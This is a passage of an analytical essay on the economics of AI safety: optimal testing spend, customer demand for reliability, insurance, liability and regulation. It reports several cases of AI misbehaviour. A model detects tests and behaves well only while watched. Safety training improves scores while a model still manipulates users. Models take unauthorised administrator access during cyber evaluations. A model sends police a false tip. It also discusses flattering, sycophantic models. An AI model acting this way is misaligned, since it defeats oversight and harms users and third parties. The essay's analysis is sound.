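| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

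However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. According to Jones's results, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. At a 1% risk, optimal spending is then zero, the result Jones reports for a 0.1% risk. At a 5% risk, it is 8.3% of GDP a year, his result for 0.5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. There can still be a case for very large spending after this correction, but only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline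 or future generations are given some weight.

The answer also depends on how effective the spending is assumed to be, and there is little evidence for that assumption. In the baseline, the first $1 billion of American spending would remove only about 0.002% of the removable risk. If the cheapest measures work much better than that, some spending is worthwhile even when the formula gives zero. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as admitting that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

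Jones calculates how much society should spend but doesn't estimate how far companies fall short of that amount. He does call the effects of AI companies' decisions on other people "huge", and thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### When safety work pays for itself

Safety work can bring a company benefits besides fewer disasters. If the month of testing in the first example also uncovered faults that would have cost the company $35 million in lost customers, it would gain $55 million in total and would run the test without outside pressure.

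Safety work may also help a company recruit. Fortune reports that Anthropic's commitment to safety seems to have attracted some leading engineers, including Leike. A reputation for caution could therefore offset part of its cost, though people also choose employers for their pay, colleagues and prospects.

Safety research has moved towards work that products need. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted published safety papers by topic. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Work on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%, and agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 18% to 1%. The 2020 shares are probably based on only a few dozen papers. The growth coincided with the spread of chatbots, which gave companies a direct use for methods that prevent misuse. More visible threats and new sources of research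 funding could also explain the change.

These benefits weaken the argument most for faults that customers would notice, such as an agent deleting files. They weaken it less for faults such as a model helping a stranger make a weapon, because the victims are not customers and such disasters are too rare to show up in sales. Underfunding therefore probably varies by type of test, which an average for "safety" would hide.

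### What would more money buy?

Testing's low share of spending doesn't prove that spending more on it would help. Smoke alarms are a tiny part of the cost of a house, but a tenth alarm in the same room adds almost nothing. Capability research also costs more because it needs enormous numbers of chips, while many tests mainly need experts and access to the model. Spending 100 times as much on capabilities as on testing could be reasonable for some kinds of risk and reckless for others.

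Yoshua Bengio and colleagues nevertheless called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, if the two measures are comparable, but the target is a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation of returns.

Gan's own model shows how much such calculations depend on the assumed returns. It assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Even so, in the model, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and chose the productivity of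 safety research to fit that group's judgement about a slower, more cautious approach. The results depend on those judgements and do not measure what extra computing power would achieve at a real company.

Extra money can also buy tests that don't work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model detects the $50 million test and behaves well only while it lasts, making the test useless. The expected reduction in risk falls from 1 percentage point to 0.4, worth $40 million, so the test costs more than it is worth, even to society. The money might then be better spent on improving test methods than on more weeks of testing.

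Experts also disagree about which tests are useful. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not fine-tuned GPT-5.5 for dangerous tasks to test it before release. It considered tests on a version without the usual refusals sufficient, because the public can't download the model and retrain it. If OpenAI is right, money spent on the fine-tuning test would have added little, though that test would matter much more if someone stole the model.

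There is no obvious shortage of people who want to do this work. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications for $2 million in research grants on AI and mental health, or less than $2,000 per application. Many may have been weak, but a larger budget could probably have funded more good projects. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, has pledged $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. It promised to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, partly in independent testing, but did not specify how much would go to testing.

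### What a delay costs other people

Testing can also delay a product that would have helped people, and a full estimate of testing's value has to include that harm. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

They can reverse the result of the first example. If users would have gained $90 million from having the model a month earlier, the total cost of the test is $140 million, and society is better off without it. But some of the company's $50 million loss may be profit that goes to a rival during the delay. If $30 million goes to the rival, society loses only the other $20 million. Users who can switch to a similar model also lose less by waiting, perhaps $10 million instead of $90 million. The total cost to society is then $30 million, and the test is a better investment than it first seemed.

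Competition therefore makes delay seem worse to a company than it is for society, as in the race models. This applies best to one chatbot among several, because users can switch to another. It applies less well when they can't, as with a medical system that has no substitute or a slowdown across the whole industry.

### The missing measurement

Companies have a reason to stop testing too early when other people bear most of the harm and the company gains little else from the work. The argument that testing and robustness work is underfunded is strongest for rare disasters that hurt outsiders and for methods that every developer could use. It is weaker for ordinary product faults. The low shares of staff and computing power devoted to this work don't show whether it is underfunded in either case.

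Nobody has measured how much an extra week or an extra million dollars of testing reduces the expected harm from a frontier model. Gan lists a similar quantity, the rate at which particular safety work reduces assessed risk, among the measurements needed to test his predictions.

Developers could measure part of the value of testing by planting known faults. Suppose engineers hid 100 faults in copies of a model, and testers who weren't told what they were found 60 in one week and 75 in two. The second week would have caught 15 more. Repeating the exercise with a larger team or better access would show whether time, people or access helps most. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the developer would still have to estimate how much harm each fault could do and whether finding it would lead to a fix. But the results would show how quickly the returns to testing diminish,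 which can't be learned from spending figures.

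## When do customers pay for reliability and truthfulness?

In much business use, buyers can tell a careful supplier from a careless one, contrary to what the argument that companies test too little assumes. An insurer that wants software to sort claims can run two models on last year's claims, compare the results with its staff's decisions, and buy the better one. If that model later gets worse, the insurer loses money and can look for another supplier.

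### Why fewer errors can justify a higher price

Businesses pay far more for the leading models than the cheapest alternatives cost. Closed models, which only their makers control, cost an average of about $0.70 per million tokens, while open models, which anyone can download, cost $0.13. These figures come from 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of research by the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

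That gap is small compared with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a job uses a million tokens, and a failed job takes $50 of an engineer's time to repair. The closed model costs 57 cents more per job, so it saves money if it lowers the failure rate by more than 1.14 percentage points (0.57/50).

Reliability is even more valuable in agents, because their mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right with probability q completes n steps without an error with probability qⁿ. Over 20 steps, an agent that is right on 95% of steps succeeds in 36% of jobs, and one that is right on 99% succeeds in 82%. Agents now account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026).

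Businesses also spend the most on AI where results are easy to check. Menlo Ventures estimates that they spend $77.3 billion a year on AI applications, including $34 billion on coding, and cites the ease of verifying results as one reason coding's share is so large. Programmers also adopted AI early and use it heavily, so verification explains only part of the spending.

None of this evidence separates reliability from other reasons to buy a model. Businesses may pay more for closed models because they are more capable, come with better support or let them avoid Chinese developers, who receive 89% of American businesses' spending on open models. To find out whether error rates predict sales, researchers would have to measure each new model's errors on the same business tasks and then track its price and market share.

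### Who is winning business customers?

Surveys disagree about which company leads. Menlo Ventures estimates each company's share of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, counts how many of 162 companies mainly used each platform to build agents in August.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
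|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Share of spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Both could be right, because a few software firms that run agents day and night could give Anthropic most of the money without making it most companies' main supplier. But Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason to be careful with Menlo's ranking.

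If Menlo Ventures' estimates are roughly right, Google lost more than half its share of spending in a year, so business customers do switch providers. Menlo concludes that "money follows capability". But a model can be more capable because it finishes more jobs correctly or because it can attempt harder ones, and the spending shares don't show which of these customers paid for.

### How easily can a business leave?

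Anthropic's business depends heavily on customers who can leave quickly. About 80% of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of their contracts let them cut usage or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power, and it must pay for much of that whether or not customers use it.

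Disappointing models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth somewhat. Mowshowitz attributes the third-quarter slowdown partly to a period of weaker quality relative to rivals, when people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions seasonal effects, and revenue still grew by about 45% in three months, so the effect of the weaker models was mild.

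Changing models is harder than the contracts suggest. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of the companies had replaced the model in a working system. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. In 45% of cases, performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model.

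These costs protect a supplier whose model is only slightly worse. Suppose a rival's model would save a company $5,000 a month by making fewer errors, but switching would cost $60,000 in engineering. The company would need a year to recover that money, and its current supplier may release a better model within a few months, so it might reasonably stay. Anthropic is also offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, which would weaken their threat to leave.

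Many buyers also know little about what they are getting. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), only 10% of companies had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance team had reviewed, and 27% of those that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open. These figures suggest that the typical buyer is not the well-informed buyer of economic theory. They don't show that buyers ignore errors, because a company can test a model's answers carefully without calculating the financial return.

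### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a good test of whether customers will pay for safety, because it has built its reputation on caution and earns most of its money from businesses. A Fortune profile put its commercial argument under the heading "Safety leads to sales". The argument is plausible for some kinds of safety. For example, a bank has good reason to pay for a model that won't reveal customers' data or delete the bank's files.

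In its prospectus of October 2026, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, the company expresses less confidence that commerce and safety go together. It acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also calls its existing safeguards "incomplete" and admits that people have got round them (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what managers expect, but they do contradict any simple claim that the safest company will win.

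Anthropic has also lost customers because of a safety position. It refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the resulting court case ends, and that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute was about what customers may do with a model rather than how often it makes mistakes, and a buyer who values accuracy may still resent limits on use.

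The first pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe defences against pressure from investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against both its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. These arrangements suggest that Anthropic does not fully trust the market to reward safety.

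Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety, so that it sounds like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic believes investors prefer safety when it requires little sacrifice.

### Which failures damage a reputation?

Reputation disciplines a seller who would lose more in future sales than it saves by cutting corners, as the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981. Suppose a supplier saves k a month on a customer by skimping on quality. Each month the customer notices with probability d and leaves, taking future profits worth V. Skimping is a bad bet if, roughly,

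d × V > k

If a supplier could save $20,000 a month by cutting quality but would lose $1 million in future profits if the customer noticed, it should maintain quality when the customer has more than a 2% chance of noticing each month. The table gives invented chances that a customer would notice each of four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Chance that the customer notices in a month | Expected loss to the supplier |
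|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | 50% | $500,000 |
| False citations | 20% | $200,000 |
| Flattering assessments of managers' plans | 1% | $10,000 |
| A disaster that happens once in 1,000 months | 0.1% | $1,000 |

Reputation easily protects customers from the first two but fails to protect them from the others. Flattery is a particularly bad case, because a manager told that her acquisition plan is excellent may think better of the product, and if the acquisition fails two years later, she can blame the economy instead of the product.

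Subtle bias is also hard to notice because each decision can look reasonable on its own. If a hiring tool recommended 50% of male applicants and 47% of equally qualified women, an employer would need to compare about 4,350 men with as many women to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Most employers never see that many applicants for similar jobs, and a large employer that does would still have to look for the gap to find it.

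Buyers can't rule out rare failures by testing a product before purchase. A buyer who runs 300 jobs without an error can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below 1%. That is reassuring for drafting emails, but an agent that makes a thousand payments a day could still get almost ten of them wrong each day.

### What public failures have cost

When an AI model fails publicly, the losses often reach its maker only indirectly. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of a A$440,000 fee to the Australian government after an academic found invented references in a report that Deloitte had prepared partly with AI, the Associated Press reported. Deloitte lost the money and suffered most of the embarrassment. It now has a strong reason to check citations, which might lead it to buy a more truthful model or just hire someone to check them.

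Investors can react much faster than customers. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023, after Reuters pointed out an error about a space telescope in an advertisement for Google's first chatbot, Bard. But investors were also worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, so Google was under pressure to move quickly as well as to be accurate.

Anthropic's failures in 2026 seem to have done it little commercial harm. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and that one used a password it found to take administrator control and reach an individual's personal information. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Within weeks of the prospectus, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and its shares rose on their first day of trading,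 according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's listing can't show that the market prefers safety to speed, because investors were also buying revenue that had grown by 1,300% in a year. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had suggested in June that a premium valuation would show this. The listing also can't prove that investors ignored the incidents, since the shares might have sold for more without them. Still, the people harmed were not Anthropic's customers and had no purchases to withdraw. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising in a document meant to inform investors, but it reflects the fact that a share price takes only investors'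 losses into account.

### Can insurers put a price on unreliability?

Insurance could make rare failures matter to buyers before they happen. If an insurer charged a company $20,000 a year to cover errors by one model and $5,000 for another, the company would pay up to $15,000 a year more for the safer one. The company wouldn't need to understand the difference, because the insurer would have tested the models.

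A few policies work roughly like this. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when a model performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. But most of the market is moving towards excluding AI risks. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that insurers were preparing these exclusions in August 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November they were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked theirs.

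Other policies don't mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where this silence could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, wants more precise terms and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

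Insurers lack the evidence to set a price. Erin Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company aims to sell the missing evidence, but if she is even roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their hacking checklists.

Insurers also have to worry about many customers making claims at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and a fault hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer must have $1 billion available. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole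 insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan.

An insurance exclusion is a crude price signal. It should make a company willing to pay more for reliability, because the company will bear its own losses, but only if the company knows it has no cover.

### Does one careful company raise the standard for all?

Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices, could improve safety even when customers can't judge it. For example, Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators. But governments had also been asking companies for safety policies, and several of these practices came from outside researchers, so competition was not the only influence.

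Costlier practices have spread less. OpenAI didn't copy Anthropic's refusal to run ads, and Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's training pause in September 2026. Anthropic has also retreated from some safeguards it once promised by default. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

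Rivals mostly copied practices that were visible and took fairly little time or money. They were much less willing to copy anything that would delay them by months or reduce their revenue. The race to the top can therefore establish a minimum standard, such as publishing a framework, but the same competition makes it hard for any company to go far beyond it.

### Safety or the appearance of safety?

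When buyers can't judge safety directly, they rely on signs of it, such as a long system card, a certificate or a reputation for care. Suppose a thorough improvement to a model costs $50 million and a polished report on its existing safeguards costs $1 million. If either would bring in an extra $10 million before subtracting its cost, a company interested only in money will write the report.

The buyer's staff may have little reason to object, because a manager who chose the supplier with the best reputation for safety can defend that choice after an accident, whether or not the supplier's model was any safer. A model can also seem safer than it is without anyone intending it. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, safety training improved a model's scores on standard tests, but the model continued to manipulate users.

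Evidence that a company is safe is more informative when it would be risky for a careless company to fake. Embedded evaluators who can publish what they see provide better evidence than a company's own report, because they could expose carelessness. Buyers could strengthen the incentive to provide such evidence by asking suppliers for it, though a single customer gains little from paying for an inspection that benefits all the others.

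### What businesses buy for everyone else

The market is good at supplying code that works, figures that match the source document, citations that exist and agents that follow ordinary instructions for longer. In each case, the person who pays is also harmed by errors, notices them soon and can trace them to the product. Buyers who are careless or slow to switch products weaken the commercial pressure to prevent these errors, but don't remove it.

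Some of the reliability work that businesses pay for also benefits consumers, because companies often build their business and consumer products on the same models. A student who asks for help with statistics benefits from work that banks paid for. But post-training and system prompts let a company treat businesses and consumers differently. It can sell a bank an assistant that gives blunt analysis and sell the bank's employees a chatbot for personal use that flatters them, and both the bank and the employees may be satisfied.

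Businesses have much less reason to pay for honest advice on personal matters, for fairness that only a large statistical comparison would reveal, or for protection against rare disasters that mostly hurt strangers. Better measurement could give them more reason to pay for some of these. If an independent tester published how often each hiring tool favoured men, an employer could compare tools without needing results from thousands of its own applicants. Measurement would help less with disasters, since a customer who knows exactly how likely a model is to harm strangers may still buy the cheaper one.

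## Which rules and penalties change the incentives?

Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so protecting strangers mostly falls to courts and governments. The table lists five ways to change what a company gains from careless or flattering design. Researchers have measured the effect of only one, in a simulated market.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence of effect |
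|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The company pays for some of the harm it does to others | Companies changed products after being sued, but other pressures were at work too |
| Design rules | Companies can't compete by using certain features | Argument only |
| Common testing duties | A company gains less by testing less than its rivals | Argument only |
| Disclosure | Outsiders can see what a company optimises | Argument only |
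| Reputation penalties | Dishonesty costs sales | Experiments with simulated sellers |

### Making companies pay for harm

Under American law, a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it was careful. A *design defect* claim typically requires showing that the product was more dangerous than users would expect, or that a safer design was feasible, such as a chatbot that drops its character when a child mentions suicide. A *negligence* claim, by contrast, requires proof that the company was careless.

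Liability raises the share of the loss that a company bears, and that share determined how much testing was worthwhile in the earlier example. But many victims never sue. If one in ten sues and half of those win full compensation, the company pays for 5% of the harm. Courts would have to award the winners 20 times their damages to make the company bear the whole loss.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge, Anne Conway, let Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design, but not where it lay in the ideas its characters expressed (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025,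 *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*). Under this distinction, a single cruel reply is harder to classify than a missing age check, which is clearly a matter of design.

No appeals court reviewed the decision. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. A secret settlement costs the companies that pay it, but their rivals and insurers can't learn what a similar failure would cost. Damages also don't deter a company that couldn't pay them, a weakness of liability that Character.AI's bankruptcy exposed nine months after the settlement.

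More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and National Law Review notes that product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services. If a court agrees, the product claims will fail, though negligence claims could survive. In another case, Google argues that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing outputs (*Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, Mealey's, 2026).

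Families also have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. In a filing, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he started using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Such cases are hard to decide because the people most vulnerable to a bad chatbot are also at risk without one.

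Liability can discourage testing. The Daily Journal reports that the judge in a federal case against OpenAI observed that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about. A company that tests thoroughly therefore creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a court can also ask what a reasonable company would have found out.

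State governments avoid some of these difficulties by suing over what companies promised. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that they led to a particular death. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on its safety claims, and Texas has also sued under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. But a company can reduce the risk of such suits by promising less, without making its product safer.

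There is some evidence that lawsuits change products. OpenAI and Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that they had introduced more parental controls in response to suits over minors' suicides. The companies also faced bad publicity and the threat of new laws at the time, so the suits may not be the only reason for the change.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their social media platforms and awarded a young woman $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Meta takes in $4.2 million in less than nine minutes, but thousands of similar cases are pending, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost it $8.4 billion. Meta expects to overturn the verdict on appeal.

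### Does the law on online speech protect chatbots?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post there. If a stranger libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the stranger but generally not Facebook. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner points out that this protection applies less clearly to chatbots, because the company's own model generates the words.

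Two rulings from March 2026 on fraudulent Facebook advertisements suggest that Section 230 may protect a platform for spreading an advertisement but not for helping to write it. In one, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the text. In the other, the defence succeeded because the plaintiffs had complained about how Meta's algorithm spread the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the plaintiffs in the first case still lost because federal securities law overrode their claims.

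Stan writes that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson says more cautiously that courts are more reluctant to apply Section 230 to AI "at least at the motion to dismiss stage" (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026)). A company that loses a motion to dismiss can still win the case later.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Meta and TikTok, holding that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued (Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026)). This makes the defence less valuable even where it applies. Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, objects that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases before they became expensive. Legal costs are hardest on small companies, but longer cases also force companies to hand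 over internal documents, which could reveal how they weigh retention against safety.

Some courts are also applying defamation law to chatbots' false statements:

- In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault by its chatbot Bard, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck also says Google deliberately biased the model against him, and cites the chatbot itself as his source. The judge declined to dismiss that theory before seeing evidence.
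- A Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, which it considered Google's own content (Techdirt's *liability*).
- OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes.

These cases give companies a reason to be accurate about identifiable people and businesses, but they don't create a legal claim for a user whose chatbot said a bad plan for a café was excellent.

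### Rules about design

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal messages. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if those are greater, which makes smaller harms worth suing over.

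SB 243 does little about engagement. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement, so the law still allows clingy farewells and teasers. The three-hour reminder also won't reach most people. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged only four to six minutes a day, but the reminder could matter for the small group whose conversations last all night.

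A suit filed in November 2026 brings a claim under SB 243 over a 13-year-old girl's use of Gemini, which she reached through Google's search page on a school laptop (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026, published by her lawyers). The court may have to decide whether a general assistant counts as a companion. If it does, the law will cover many more products than companion apps.

More state laws followed. New York banned "unsafe" chatbot interactions with children in October 2026 and California enacted 13 child-safety bills, according to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026). It is too early to know their effect. Products may also change faster than legislators can define them. For example, rules written for conversations don't obviously cover an agent that works unprompted and sends notifications.

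The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry imposes no design rules, but it puts pressure on companies, mainly because their answers could lead to enforcement.

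Limits on engaging speech also raise a constitutional question, because the First Amendment protects both speaking and receiving speech. In Garcia's case, Conway let Character.AI invoke its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech (National Law Review). She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (Futurism). Her ruling was preliminary, and other courts may disagree.

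One defender of free-speech protection for chatbots warns that without it, a government could require them to express only approved political views. She points to a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). In a similar dispute over social media, Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November 2026 to block a California law meant to protect minors from addiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

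Whether a rule survives a free-speech challenge probably depends on how it is worded. A ban on replies such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" targets particular words, so it is more vulnerable than a limit on selling extra messages to children. Rules against night-time notifications fall in between, because they restrict a product feature that delivers speech.

### The same tests for every company

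A company loses less by testing if its rivals must test too. In the two-company race, a large enough penalty for rushing led both companies to test fully. Actual penalties vary greatly in size.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce any large-scale risks they find and report serious incidents. An accompanying voluntary code lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

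California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company with revenue of $40 billion a year can save $50 million by illegally skipping a month of testing. The maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, so the company would lose money on average by skipping if the chance of that fine were above about 4%. A single Californian penalty of $1 million would leave it $49 million better off even if the state were certain to catch it. California's law, SB 53, therefore relies more on publicity than on fines. It also lets each company write its own framework, so companies that expect enforcement have a reason to promise less.

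Congress was considering stronger rules in December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals. Each would create a federal regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else they would do:

- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This targets the decision to rush most directly.
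- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The second provision addresses cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim was not a customer.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would give the government these powers without setting binding federal safety standards for companies to meet.

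None of these would override stronger state laws. The White House has instead proposed replacing state rules with a single national standard. It also recommends that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Such a limit on liability would remove one of the few ways to make a developer pay when someone uses its model to commit a crime.

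Critics of such laws argue that compliance costs favour large companies. A fixed cost of $5 million is about 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion a year, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. Legislators have partly met this objection. SB 53 imposes its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the European rules apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computation. However, a small company exempt from these rules can also release a dangerous model, and this becomes easier as training gets cheaper.

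A duty to test can also lead companies to run tests only for the record. If a law requires only that a company run an evaluation, the cheapest one is enough to comply. Regulators could instead plant faults and check whether the company's testers find them, or have outsiders choose some of the tests. Requiring a regulator's approval is a stronger check, but only if the regulator's staff understand the models well enough to refuse a bad application.

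Rules are also slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. A law that requires companies to look for new risks will stay useful longer than one that lists particular tests.

### Publishing what a model is optimised for

None of these testing duties would necessarily reveal whether a company gives users' approval too much weight. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former officials of American consumer protection agencies, proposes questions that could. It asks how companies keep measures of accuracy separate from measures of satisfaction during training, and who approves each release. It also asks whether they have A/B tested more and less flattering versions for their effect on retention or paid subscriptions, and whether executives responsible for sycophancy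 are paid according to user growth.

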